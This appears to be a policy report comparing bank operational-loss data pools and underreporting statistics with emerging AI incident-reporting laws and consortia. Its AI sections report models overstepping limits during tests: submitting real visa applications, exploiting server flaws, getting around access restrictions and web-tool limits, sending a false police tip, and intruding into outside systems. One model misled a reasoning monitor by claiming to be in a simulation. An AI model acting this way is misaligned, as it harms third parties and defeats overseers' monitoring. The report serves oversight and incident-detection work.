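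These figures suggest that pooled data show fairly consistently which events are common, but not which cost the most. A bank that divided its loss-prevention budget according to the 2004 figures would have spent four-fifths of it on client disputes, largely because of a handful of cases. The figures can't show whether banks began to treat their clients worse, because different banks took part each time and the 2004 exercise covered only institutions with a presence in the US.

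### How ORX works

ORX, the industry body behind several of the standards discussed earlier, started as a way for banks to exchange loss data. Over a dozen large banks planned it as Basel II was taking shape, according to the Risk.net article *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*. They chose Switzerland for its privacy and confidentiality laws. They had a financial motive, since a bank that qualified to use its own model might reduce its operational risk capital by 25%. Fred Peemoeller, then head of operational risk at Deutsche Bank, said large banks still struggled to assemble complete and accurate data.

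ORX membership is open to banks, insurers and asset managers that can submit data in the required format. A new member in 2026 pays £59,500 to join and £47,250 a year, according to ORX. ORX's *Articles of Association* (2020) allow the managing board to reject an applicant without giving a reason.

ORX members may classify losses however they like internally. Before submitting the data, they remove customers' details and must convert the losses to ORX's categories. Anyone can download ORX's reporting standards for free, according to its *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025), but not the loss data.

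Banks submit data every quarter, and ORX checks its quality before releasing anything, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*. Under the 2011 standards, a bank sent its whole loss history each quarter so that it could correct old records. Banks reported losses of €20,000 or more. If a record failed one of ORX's tests, the accounting firm PwC contacted the bank and passed on its answer. According to Laycock, ORX could query a suspicious loss without contacting the bank directly.

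ORX tried to hide which bank had reported each loss. Banks told ORX the country of each loss, but other members saw only the region. When new members contributed past losses, ORX waited until it could release the histories of at least four banks together. If it had added one bank's history alone, members could have identified that bank's losses by comparing the database before and after. For a similar reason, a bank that leaves ORX can't remove its records from the pool.

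ORX members can download individual losses or run reports that compare their bank with its peers. Under ORX's Articles, a bank can normally see reports only from the databases to which it contributes, and ORX can fine or expel members that break the rules. Outsiders can buy some summaries, such as the *Annual banking operational risk loss data report*, which covered 2018 to 2023 and cost £1,500.

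After its first five years, ORX had 36 members and 63,554 loss events worth €21.8 billion, according to the Risk.net article *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* lists 1,292,110 events and €674 billion in gross losses in the database, and 79 banks contributed to the latest analysis. The database now has about 20 times as many events from roughly twice as many institutions, mostly because it has accumulated two more decades of losses.

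The size of the pool lets members see changes that a single bank might mistake for bad luck. Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. A bank whose system failures had become more expensive could check the pooled data to see whether its peers had the same problem.

ORX also runs *ORX News*, a collection of public reports kept separate from its members' data. ORX doesn't ask members to confirm what the press has reported about them. This separation probably protects the exchange, because adding details from a confidential record to a public article would reveal which bank had submitted the record.

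### Using other banks' losses

A bank can use the pool to estimate the cost of a type of loss it hasn't had. If it has never had to compensate customers for unsuitable pensions, for example, its managers can look up what such cases cost other banks, ask whether their own salespeople work in a similar way, and decide how much insurance to buy. In the 2008 exercise, many banks had about 20 times as many hypothetical losses above €10 million as real ones, so they had few large losses of their own to check their estimates against.

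Losses at a huge bank may be a poor guide to losses at a small one, so banks relate losses to an exposure indicator such as assets or income. In 2008 the typical bank had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more a year for every €1 billion of assets. A bank with €50 billion of assets would expect about 41. If it recorded only 20, it might have unusually good controls, or its staff might not have reported every loss.

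The losses and the exposure indicator must cover the same activities. Suppose a bank earns €6 billion a year, €2 billion of it in the United States, and submits only its 400 losses from outside the United States. Dividing by its total income gives 67 losses per €1 billion of income, but the rate for the business it reported is 100. Under ORX's 2011 standards, banks were to leave out the income from any activity whose losses they left out.

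Even a correct loss rate may not apply in every region. In the 2008 exercise, the typical Japanese bank had far fewer losses for its size than banks elsewhere, and the typical North American bank had more. The size of large losses varied less between regions. The Basel Committee also cautioned that assets, income and capital are imperfect measures of how much operational risk a bank takes.

Scaling the size of a single loss is harder than scaling the number of losses. A simple formula is:

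scaled loss = other bank's loss × (own income / other bank's income)^*a*

Suppose a bank with an income of €20 billion paid €400 million over unsuitable pensions, and a bank with an income of €1 billion wants to estimate what a similar case might cost. If *a* is 1, losses grow in proportion to income and the estimate is €20 million. If *a* is 0, size makes no difference and the estimate is €400 million. If *a* is 0.5, it is about €89 million.

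The right value of *a* probably depends on the event. A bank with fewer customers will have fewer people to compensate over their pensions, which suggests a value near 1. But a clerk who types an extra zero into a large payment could cost a small bank as much as a big one, which suggests a value near 0.

Banks also have to avoid scaling for size twice. If a bank a tenth the size of its peers assumes that it will have a tenth as many losses and that each will be a tenth as large, its expected annual loss falls to a hundredth of theirs. That is reasonable only if both the number and the size of losses shrink in proportion to the bank's size.

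Anonymity makes it harder to scale losses. To scale a loss by the formula, a bank needs to know the income of the bank that suffered it, and in a small region that figure could be enough to identify that bank. A consortium can more safely publish the ratio of total losses to total income, but that ratio doesn't help anyone adjust an individual loss.

### Which kinds exist for AI

The three main AI collections, the AIID, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, mostly resemble ORX News. The AIID and AIAAIC also accept submissions from the public, and the AIID ranks its submitters on a leaderboard to encourage them to send more, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

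All three usually name the companies involved, whereas ORX's exchange is designed to prevent companies from being identified. A hospital choosing a note-taking tool can look up the supplier's past failures, while a bank can't use the ORX exchange to find out which competitors have the worst fraud controls. But an AI company gains nothing by reporting an embarrassing failure to the AIID, because it can read everyone else's incidents without contributing. The databases therefore depend largely on press coverage, which introduces biases that the next section examines.

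Laws are beginning to create supervisory collections of AI incident reports. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. California requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Each law produces a separate collection, and the EU and California definitions would each cover some incidents that the other excludes.

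The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That could help one developer warn another about a new attack. ORX, by contrast, collects routine failures as well as alarming ones, in a fixed format every quarter. A developer needs that sort of record to learn how often a safeguard fails.

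### The US federal process

The US government began building a national reporting system in October 2026. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House had published an executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September. President Trump then named four officials to lead a task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

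*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force's first action followed an incident at Anthropic. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the incident, and the task force then told developers they must disclose such incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

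The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It chose Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents.

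The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also created channels for reporting near misses, which banks' loss pools mostly exclude. A case is not a control incident if an attacker's instructions were the main cause of the agent's behaviour. A jailbreak could therefore belong in Michael's system but not in the agencies' count, so anyone who combines the two will need to keep their categories separate.

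The federal process resembles a supervisory pool, but it has less legal force than DORA or Malaysia's rules. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and its first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. However, Michael threatened to use export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. In November the task force reportedly urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report incidents, but the details are uncertain because the source is *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent.

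Hoefer describes the new channels as carrying information from developers to the agencies. What developers get back will depend on what the agencies decide to publish. The Basel Committee's exercises are a useful precedent, because banks that submitted losses could at least read detailed tables of all participants' combined results.

### What an AI consortium would need

No source seems to set out how ORX's model would apply to AI developers, so what follows is an inference from its rules.

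A consortium has to offer members something they can't read for free in the AIID, such as the technical cause of each incident, the safeguards that failed, and near misses that never became public. It also has to stop members from taking more than they give. If one developer submits 40 incidents and another submits two, the second may be hiding failures or may simply have had fewer, so requiring everyone to submit the same number would be unfair. In its 2011 standards, ORX instead expected each bank to arrange an annual independent review of its data. An AI consortium would probably need such reviews too.

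AI developers also lack the financial motive that the banks had when they founded ORX, since no regulator offers them anything like a lower capital requirement for having good incident data. A consortium may not need that motive, because dozens of banks still contribute to the pool even though the current Basel formula uses only a bank's own losses. But those banks already had the records and the staff. A government that wanted a consortium could, for example, count membership in a developer's favour when buying AI systems.

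ORX can hide one bank among 79, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so removing their names would do little to hide them. If two developers pool their incidents and the total is 90, the one that contributed 20 knows that the other contributed 70. With five developers, a member can't work out a rival's exact count by subtraction, but an unusual incident may still reveal which developer it came from. For example, a record of an agent breaking out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's servers would point to very few firms.

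Merging countries into regions, as ORX does, doesn't solve this, because engineers need the details that make an incident recognisable. The consortium could delay publication, or have an independent body read the full records and send members only a description of the fault and the remedy. It could also accept that members will recognise one another and rely on a contract to stop them passing the information on.

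A larger pool would be easier to build among companies that use AI than among those that develop it, because thousands of companies use AI and an existing consortium could help collect the data. If a bank's chatbot causes a loss that meets ORX's threshold, the loss should already be in ORX's pool. ORX's current standards include flags for risk themes, so adding an AI flag would let members find such cases without founding a new institution. ORX's *Cyber event data exchange* has just over 25 subscribers and records non-financial effects as well as financial ones, which suggests that a pool needn't be huge or limited to money. However, a pool of banks would mostly record the effects of AI failures on the banks themselves.

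Competition law generally restricts rivals from exchanging commercially sensitive information, such as future prices or product plans. Banks can share past losses fairly safely, especially when nobody can tell which bank had them. AI incident records are riskier to share, because a report of what went wrong in testing might reveal what an unreleased model can do or why its launch is late. If members also agreed to hold back a product until they had fixed a shared fault, a competition authority might ask whether they were protecting the public or limiting competition.

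Limiting the records to past incidents and sending them through an independent administrator would reduce the danger. ORX's Articles also say that members' duties are not meant to restrict their commercial business. But there are so few AI developers that lawyers may hesitate to rely on anonymity, and companies would probably want written guidance from competition authorities or a legal exemption before sharing much.

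An exemption from antitrust law wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits over an incident. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when. ORX can't promise its members complete secrecy either, because its confidentiality rules make exceptions for legal orders and requests from a member's regulator. The reported federal offer concerns action by regulators, so an injured customer could presumably still sue and request the records. Lawmakers could bar the use of a consortium's reports as evidence but leave the underlying logs and emails available, so that a company couldn't keep those records out of court by reporting the incident.

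## Missing events: reporting thresholds and underreporting

An event can be missing from a database because the rules exclude it or because nobody recorded it. Suppose a bank must record every loss of €20,000 or more. It can leave out a clerk's €5,000 payment error without breaking the rules. If a €50,000 error is missing, the clerk may have hidden it, a manager may have forgotten to enter it, or the bank may not have noticed the loss.

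Anyone who knows the reporting threshold can roughly allow for the small errors it excludes. Missing large errors are harder to allow for because nobody knows how many there are, and lowering the threshold wouldn't reveal them.

### Thresholds in the first bank survey

The Basel Committee asked the 30 banks in its first survey to report losses of at least €10,000 or $10,000. Only seven used that cutoff for all their business lines. Twelve used a lower one throughout, three used a higher one, three mixed different cutoffs, and five didn't state theirs. The instructions didn't specify whether to apply the cutoff before or after subtracting recoveries, though most banks seem to have applied it before.

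Because many banks reported smaller losses than they had to, the survey gives an idea of what a €10,000 threshold hides.

| Size of loss | Events | Share of events | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €10,000 | 16,039 | 59% | 1% |
| €10,000 to €50,000 | 8,156 | 30% | 7% |
| €50,000 to €1 million | 2,891 | 11% | 20% |
| Over €1 million | 284 | 1% | 73% |

The true share of small losses was probably higher than 59%, since some of the banks had left theirs out.

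With a €10,000 threshold, a supervisor would still have seen almost all of the total value of losses. But a manager trying to reduce payment errors would have lost most of the evidence, because 62% of the losses under execution, delivery and process management were below €10,000. When the Basel Committee removed the small losses, the mix of categories hardly changed. The threshold had more effect on the number of events, since a bank that recorded everything could seem to have more than twice as many as an identical bank with a €10,000 threshold.

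### Estimating what a threshold hides

Statisticians call data "truncated" when events below a cutoff are missing and the data don't show how many there were. To estimate how many are missing, an analyst has to assume something about how loss sizes are distributed. Analysts often assume they are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

Suppose the natural logarithms of a bank's losses have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. The median loss is then about €2,980. The logarithm of €20,000 is 9.90, which is 0.95 standard deviations above the mean:

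(9.90 − 8) / 2 = 0.95

On a bell curve, about 83% of cases fall below that point. A bank with a €20,000 threshold therefore records about 17% of its losses, so if it has recorded 100, it has had about 586 in total.

| | All losses | Losses of €20,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 586 | 100 |
| Average size | €22,000 | €110,000 |
| Total value | €12.9 million | €11.0 million |

The threshold excludes 83% of the events but only 15% of the total amount lost, so the average recorded loss is five times the true average.

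The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the mean of the logarithms were 7 instead of 8, the same 100 recorded losses would imply about 1,360 in total. With only 100 large losses, an analyst might not be able to tell which figure was closer. A sample of small losses would help, so a bank could record every loss for one month a year and apply its normal threshold for the other 11.

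Changing the threshold creates a false trend. If the bank in the example lowered it to €10,000, the number of losses it records would rise from 100 to 160 even though nothing else had changed. Inflation has a similar effect when the threshold stays fixed in euros. If inflation raised every loss by 10%, seven more would exceed the threshold.

AI incident databases and laws also have thresholds, but most depend on the kind or severity of harm. Without a common unit such as money, nobody can fit a curve to the recorded incidents and estimate how many fell below the threshold. A regulator that receives ten reports of deaths can't use them to estimate how many people had minor injuries or lost their savings.

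### How complete were the banks' records?

In the first survey, six banks called their data fully comprehensive, and five more thought theirs were complete for at least some business lines or event types. The remaining 19 said their data weren't complete for any, or that they couldn't tell.

The number of losses a bank reported was a poor guide to how complete its data was. Five banks reported 50 or fewer over three years, and at least one reported none. One of the six banks with comprehensive data reported between 101 and 200, far fewer than some banks whose data had gaps. The banks also assessed their own data, so a bank that didn't know about its missing losses could honestly have called its records complete.

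By 2008 banks had made considerable progress in recording losses, but the Basel Committee didn't fully explain why the number of losses relative to bank size still differed so much between regions. Japanese banks, which reported the fewest, may have had better controls or faced fewer lawsuits, or they may have left more losses unrecorded.

The 2008 data offer some evidence against the last explanation. The 18 Japanese banks submitted about 325,000 losses, an average of 18,000 each, while the 11 Australian banks submitted an average of about 2,500 each. Fewer than 1% of the Japanese losses reached €20,000, compared with 12% of the Australian ones. Banks that record thousands of small losses seem unlikely to overlook many large ones. But one or two banks with very detailed records could account for most of the Japanese total, so this isn't conclusive.

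Better records can also make a bank look worse. Banks that modelled their own operational risk reported more losses of at least €100,000, relative to their size, than banks that used simpler methods. The Basel Committee thought this might be partly because the first group were larger and more complex and had more mature systems for collecting data. A supervisor who ranked banks by recorded losses could therefore criticise the banks that recorded their losses most thoroughly.

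### Correcting for what the press leaves out

Public reports have a different gap, because large losses are more likely than small ones to reach a newspaper or a court. De Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tried to correct for this in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (2003). They used two commercial databases of losses over $1 million, compiled from news reports, court filings and companies' filings with the US securities regulator.

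An invented example shows the problem.

| Size of loss | All losses | Chance of becoming public | Losses in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 90 | 60% | 54 |
| Over $100 million | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 244 |

In reality, 10% of these losses exceed $10 million, but in the database 26% do. A bank that relied on the database would overestimate the likely size of its next loss and hold too much capital.

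If the analyst knew the chances in the third column, the correction would be simple division. Since nobody knows them, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimated them together with the true distribution of losses. They treated each loss as having its own hidden cutoff, which varies at random, and assumed that it becomes public only if it is larger than that cutoff. This gives:

share of public losses at size *x* = *f*(*x*) × *G*(*x*) / (sum of *f* × *G* over all sizes)

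Here *f*(*x*) is the share of all losses at size *x*, and *G*(*x*) is the chance that a loss of that size becomes public.

To separate *f* from *G*, they needed an assumption about the shape of *f*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, large events, suggests that the logarithms of losses above a high threshold follow an exponential distribution. Each time the cutoff rises tenfold, the same fraction of the remaining losses should then exceed it. In the example's complete list, one loss in ten exceeds $10 million, and one in ten of those exceeds $100 million. In the database, the fractions are 26% and 16%. The mismatch suggests that smaller losses are missing, and fitting the model means finding the combination of *f* and *G* that best reproduces it.

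De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that the bias was significant and that correcting it considerably reduced the estimated capital a bank would need. Their corrected estimates were consistent with the $2 billion to $7 billion that some large international banks were then setting aside for operational risk.

The method depends on the exponential assumption. If mid-sized losses were rarer than that assumption implies, the method would wrongly count the shortfall as losses the press had missed. It also can't detect underreporting that is the same at every loss size. If half of all losses never became public, whatever their size, the remaining half would have the same distribution.

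Factors other than size also affect coverage. The typical loss recorded outside the United States was about twice as large as the typical American one. Foreign losses may have been larger, or the databases' compilers may have heard only about the largest. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues suspected that data collection might differ between countries, so they restricted their analysis to the United States. Even there, they couldn't tell whether losses varied between business lines because the risks differed or because the reporting did. They also found few losses from system failures, and suggested that such losses might be rare, seldom disclosed or often misclassified.

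AI incident databases rely on similar sources, and a fatal crash is surely more likely to get into them than a wrong invoice. But the correction would be hard to apply here, because AI incidents have no single measure of size and much of their coverage probably depends on whether they make a good news story. For example, an AI system that submits a strange government form may get more attention than one that rejects a thousand job applicants.

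A regulator could measure the bias by checking how many of the incidents in its own files also appear in a public database. Suppose it has 50 reports of physical injury and 150 of privacy violations, and the AIID contains 30 of the injuries and 15 of the privacy violations. An injury would then have a 60% chance of appearing in the AIID and a privacy violation a 10% chance. Researchers could use those figures to adjust the public totals, provided that the regulator's files weren't missing the same incidents as the AIID.

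### When recording a loss costs money

A €20 million loss adds €2 million to a bank's ten-year average annual loss for a decade. Where the Basel capital formula takes past losses into account, this can raise the bank's capital requirement. A bank that leaves the loss out of its data avoids any increase until someone discovers the omission.

Splitting a loss is a less obvious way to achieve the same thing. The Basel rules normally set the minimum size for inclusion at €20,000. If a faulty fee calculation costs a bank €30,000, and staff enter it as two unrelated losses of €15,000, neither is included.

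Banks use risk models when they set bonuses and decide where to invest, according to de Fontnouvelle and colleagues, so managers have good reason to check the capital attributed to their departments. They will probably dispute losses that belong to other departments, which makes the data more accurate, but they have little reason to report losses that nobody else has found.

Supervisors have tried to discourage banks from concealing losses. A bank with poor data can't use a good loss record to lower its capital requirement, which removes the reward for leaving losses unrecorded. Independent reviewers must also check the data, and can look for payments in the accounts that don't match any recorded loss. A bank needs its supervisor's approval to exclude an old loss from a business it no longer runs. Larger banks must publish their annual losses, so outsiders can ask about a sudden fall.

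These checks work best when money has left the bank. They are much weaker for an overcharge that customers never noticed, because it makes the accounts look better than they should. National supervisors may remove losses from the formula, which takes away this motive for hiding losses but also the reward for preventing them.

An honest incident report can expose an AI developer to bad publicity, lawsuits and investigations, even though the developer's capital doesn't depend on its incident count. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's new law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to submit and setting strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest.

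### Three laws on AI incidents

The main AI reporting laws use different thresholds and deadlines.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the most capable models | Developers of the most capable models |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | The same definition as California's |
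| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Start date | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Sidhu and colleagues describe the triggers for all three laws and the deadlines for the first two. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to a December 2025 announcement from the governor's office.

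The European rules are more complicated than the table suggests. Article 73 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and EU institutions have moved to postpone the rules for those systems. Since August 2025, a separate part of the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and this duty is more relevant to a company such as OpenAI.

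California's law is already in effect. A report must include the date and nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, according to O'Melveny, another law firm. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents.

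"Catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An AI system that caused $900 million of damage without injuring anybody would normally fall below this threshold.

The public won't see the individual reports, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, will publish its own report about the incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). If there are only a few incidents, it may have to leave out much of the detail to protect trade secrets.

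### The Hugging Face breach and California's threshold

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a breach of Hugging Face. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The legal definition probably explains why. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage seems to have been far less than $1 billion. The remaining provision, on deception, requires a model to have deceived its own developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company's servers doesn't necessarily meet that test.

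OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI. But the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, and they don't require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The breach is therefore missing from California's mandatory reports because SB 53's definition excludes it, not because OpenAI underreported it. Stricter enforcement wouldn't bring such cases into the reports, so legislators would have to change the definition. GovAI recommends including near misses as well as incidents during testing and internal use.

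California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries cover possible events, so a developer could submit one on time without mentioning an actual break-in.

### How Anthropic found the visa forms

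An event can go unnoticed for months even when the developer has a record of it. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. A department official said that the model hadn't compromised any systems.

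The next day Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which grouped the behaviour it had found into four categories. The company's models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool. Some cases involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies.

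Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact. The public learned of the visa forms from the State Department official and of another case from the Philadelphia police, who had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

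Curi and colleagues report that the White House task force called its demand for immediate disclosure "not optional" but didn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to disclose. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar submissions, though it may make some tests less realistic.

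None of the three laws would clearly have required a report about the visa forms, since the applications caused no injury or serious damage. In a comparable case at a bank, test software might send out 20 real payments that all bounce. The bank would probably treat this as a near miss and leave it out of its loss data.

### Undetected or unreported?

The visa forms followed a more serious discovery. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic at first reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

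That review missed some transcripts (records of what a model did during a test). Anthropic came across them in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in them. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or worse severity.

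| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August or early September | By 9 September |
| First three intrusions | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October |
| Visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

In each case, detection took longer than notification, often much longer. Better monitoring could have saved months, whereas a shorter reporting deadline would have saved days. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out takes a lot of work. Having people review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken more than 760,000 hours.

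A deadline that starts at discovery can therefore favour a developer that doesn't look for incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. One searches its records, finds eight and reports them within 15 days. The other doesn't search, finds one by accident and reports it within 15 days. Both have obeyed the law, but the second appears eight times as safe when judged by the number of incidents reported.

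It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company failed to detect an incident or failed to report it. US lawmakers asked Anthropic twice whether anybody there or at its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In their follow-up letter, from the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained that Anthropic's first response hadn't addressed the question. The answer affects the remedy, because if nobody had looked at the logs the company would need monitoring, whereas if somebody had seen the traffic and said nothing it would need clearer internal rules or protection for staff who speak up.

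Matias and Zhang point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe incidents involving them. They argue that reporting duties should cover the whole supply chain, so that companies that build products on these models would also have to report.

### Near misses

One reason to report near misses is statistical. Suppose a developer's agents get past the first safeguard 100 times a year, and the last one stops them 98 times. Chance alone will often move the count of two incidents by 70%, but it will usually move the count of 98 near misses by only about 10%. A real deterioration should therefore be visible much sooner in the near misses.

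This works only if near misses and incidents have similar causes. If the 98 near misses are mostly agents opening a forbidden web page by mistake, and the two incidents are deliberate attempts to steal passwords, a fall in near misses is weak evidence of a fall in incidents.

Under the US agencies' voluntary guidance, a near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but made one imminent or "reasonably foreseeable". Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

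The volume of near-miss reports could be a problem. Developers' automated monitors already produce many alerts, and people have to sort the real problems from the false alarms. If a developer had 5,000 near misses a year and spent two hours on each report, it would need about six full-time staff to write them. The regulator would also need people to read them.

"Reasonably foreseeable" also leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. One company may report every blocked attempt to reach the internet, and another only those that nearly succeeded. A regulator would probably get more consistent data from a short list of events that monitors can detect automatically, such as an agent using a password it wasn't given. Developers could submit monthly counts of these events and write full reports only on the most serious. The counts would help the regulator track one developer over time, but using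 them to rank developers would make those with the best monitors look worse.

### Protecting those who report

Employees may know about an incident that their company hasn't disclosed. SB 53 strengthened protection for whistleblowers at AI developers, according to the California Senate's analysis of the bill. Protecting whistleblowers takes fairly few resources and helps reveal some incidents that a company would prefer to hide. But it only works if an employee recognises the problem, so it wouldn't have revealed the January intrusion if nobody had read the transcript.

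Protecting companies is more controversial. GovAI recommends a trial of "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. The risk is that a careless developer could escape the consequences of its mistakes by reporting them. A narrower arrangement would waive only the penalties connected with reporting. If a developer's agent damaged a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could still claim compensation, but the regulator wouldn't fine the developer for discovering the incident late.

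A company may write more frankly if its incident report is kept confidential, but then other developers can't learn from the report and outside researchers can't check whether the regulator acted on it. One compromise would be to publish only the cause and the remedy, though readers might still recognise the company.

### Finding incidents independently

A regulator can also rely less on what developers choose to disclose. For example, KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. People outside the company may also notice things that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

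Victims can't be relied on to notice incidents, though. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Automated monitors can miss incidents too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed one of its most worrying incidents. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious software to a public website while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning misled the monitor. Anthropic's monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

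Outside investigators can look for incidents the developer missed, but they need access to sensitive records. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts beyond the period of the known incidents, and allowed staff to share confidential information. Doing this routinely for every developer would be expensive. It would also raise privacy concerns if the records included customers' conversations, though test transcripts mostly don't.

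Two independent searches have a further benefit, because their overlap gives an estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For incidents:

estimated total = first list × second list / incidents on both lists

If a developer finds 40 incidents, outside investigators find 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together they have found 58, so about 42 are missing from both lists. The estimate is probably too low, because spectacular incidents leave more traces and are easier for both groups to find.

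Anthropic's second search found the same four intrusions as its first. The formula would therefore put the number of missing intrusions at zero, but the searches weren't independent. The same company ran both, and both could have missed the same cases if the reviewing model tends to believe another model's claim that it is in a simulation. METR's findings would be a better second list if its investigators searched for new incidents without starting from the four Anthropic had already found.

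## What event data can support: capital, rates and oversight

Banks used loss records with gaps like these to calculate how much capital to hold. Under Basel II's advanced measurement approach, a bank could build its own model of operational losses if its supervisor approved. The model had to estimate the annual loss that the bank would exceed only once in 1,000 years, and the bank held enough capital to cover it.

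### From loss records to a capital figure

In a typical model, a bank fitted separate distributions to the number and size of its recorded losses in each category, such as external fraud in retail banking. The frequency distribution gives the chance of each possible number of losses in a year. The severity distribution gives the chance that a loss exceeds any particular size.

The bank then simulated one year of losses a million times. In each run, the program drew a number of losses, such as 12, drew that many loss sizes from the severity distribution, and added them up. The bank sorted the annual totals and took the 1,000th largest, which is the annual loss it would expect to exceed about once in 1,000 years.

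The bank repeated this for every category and combined the results. Adding them assumes that every category has its worst year at the same time, so the bank could use a lower total if it could justify that total to its supervisor. It also had to consider other banks' losses, hypothetical losses suggested by its experts, and the state of its own controls.

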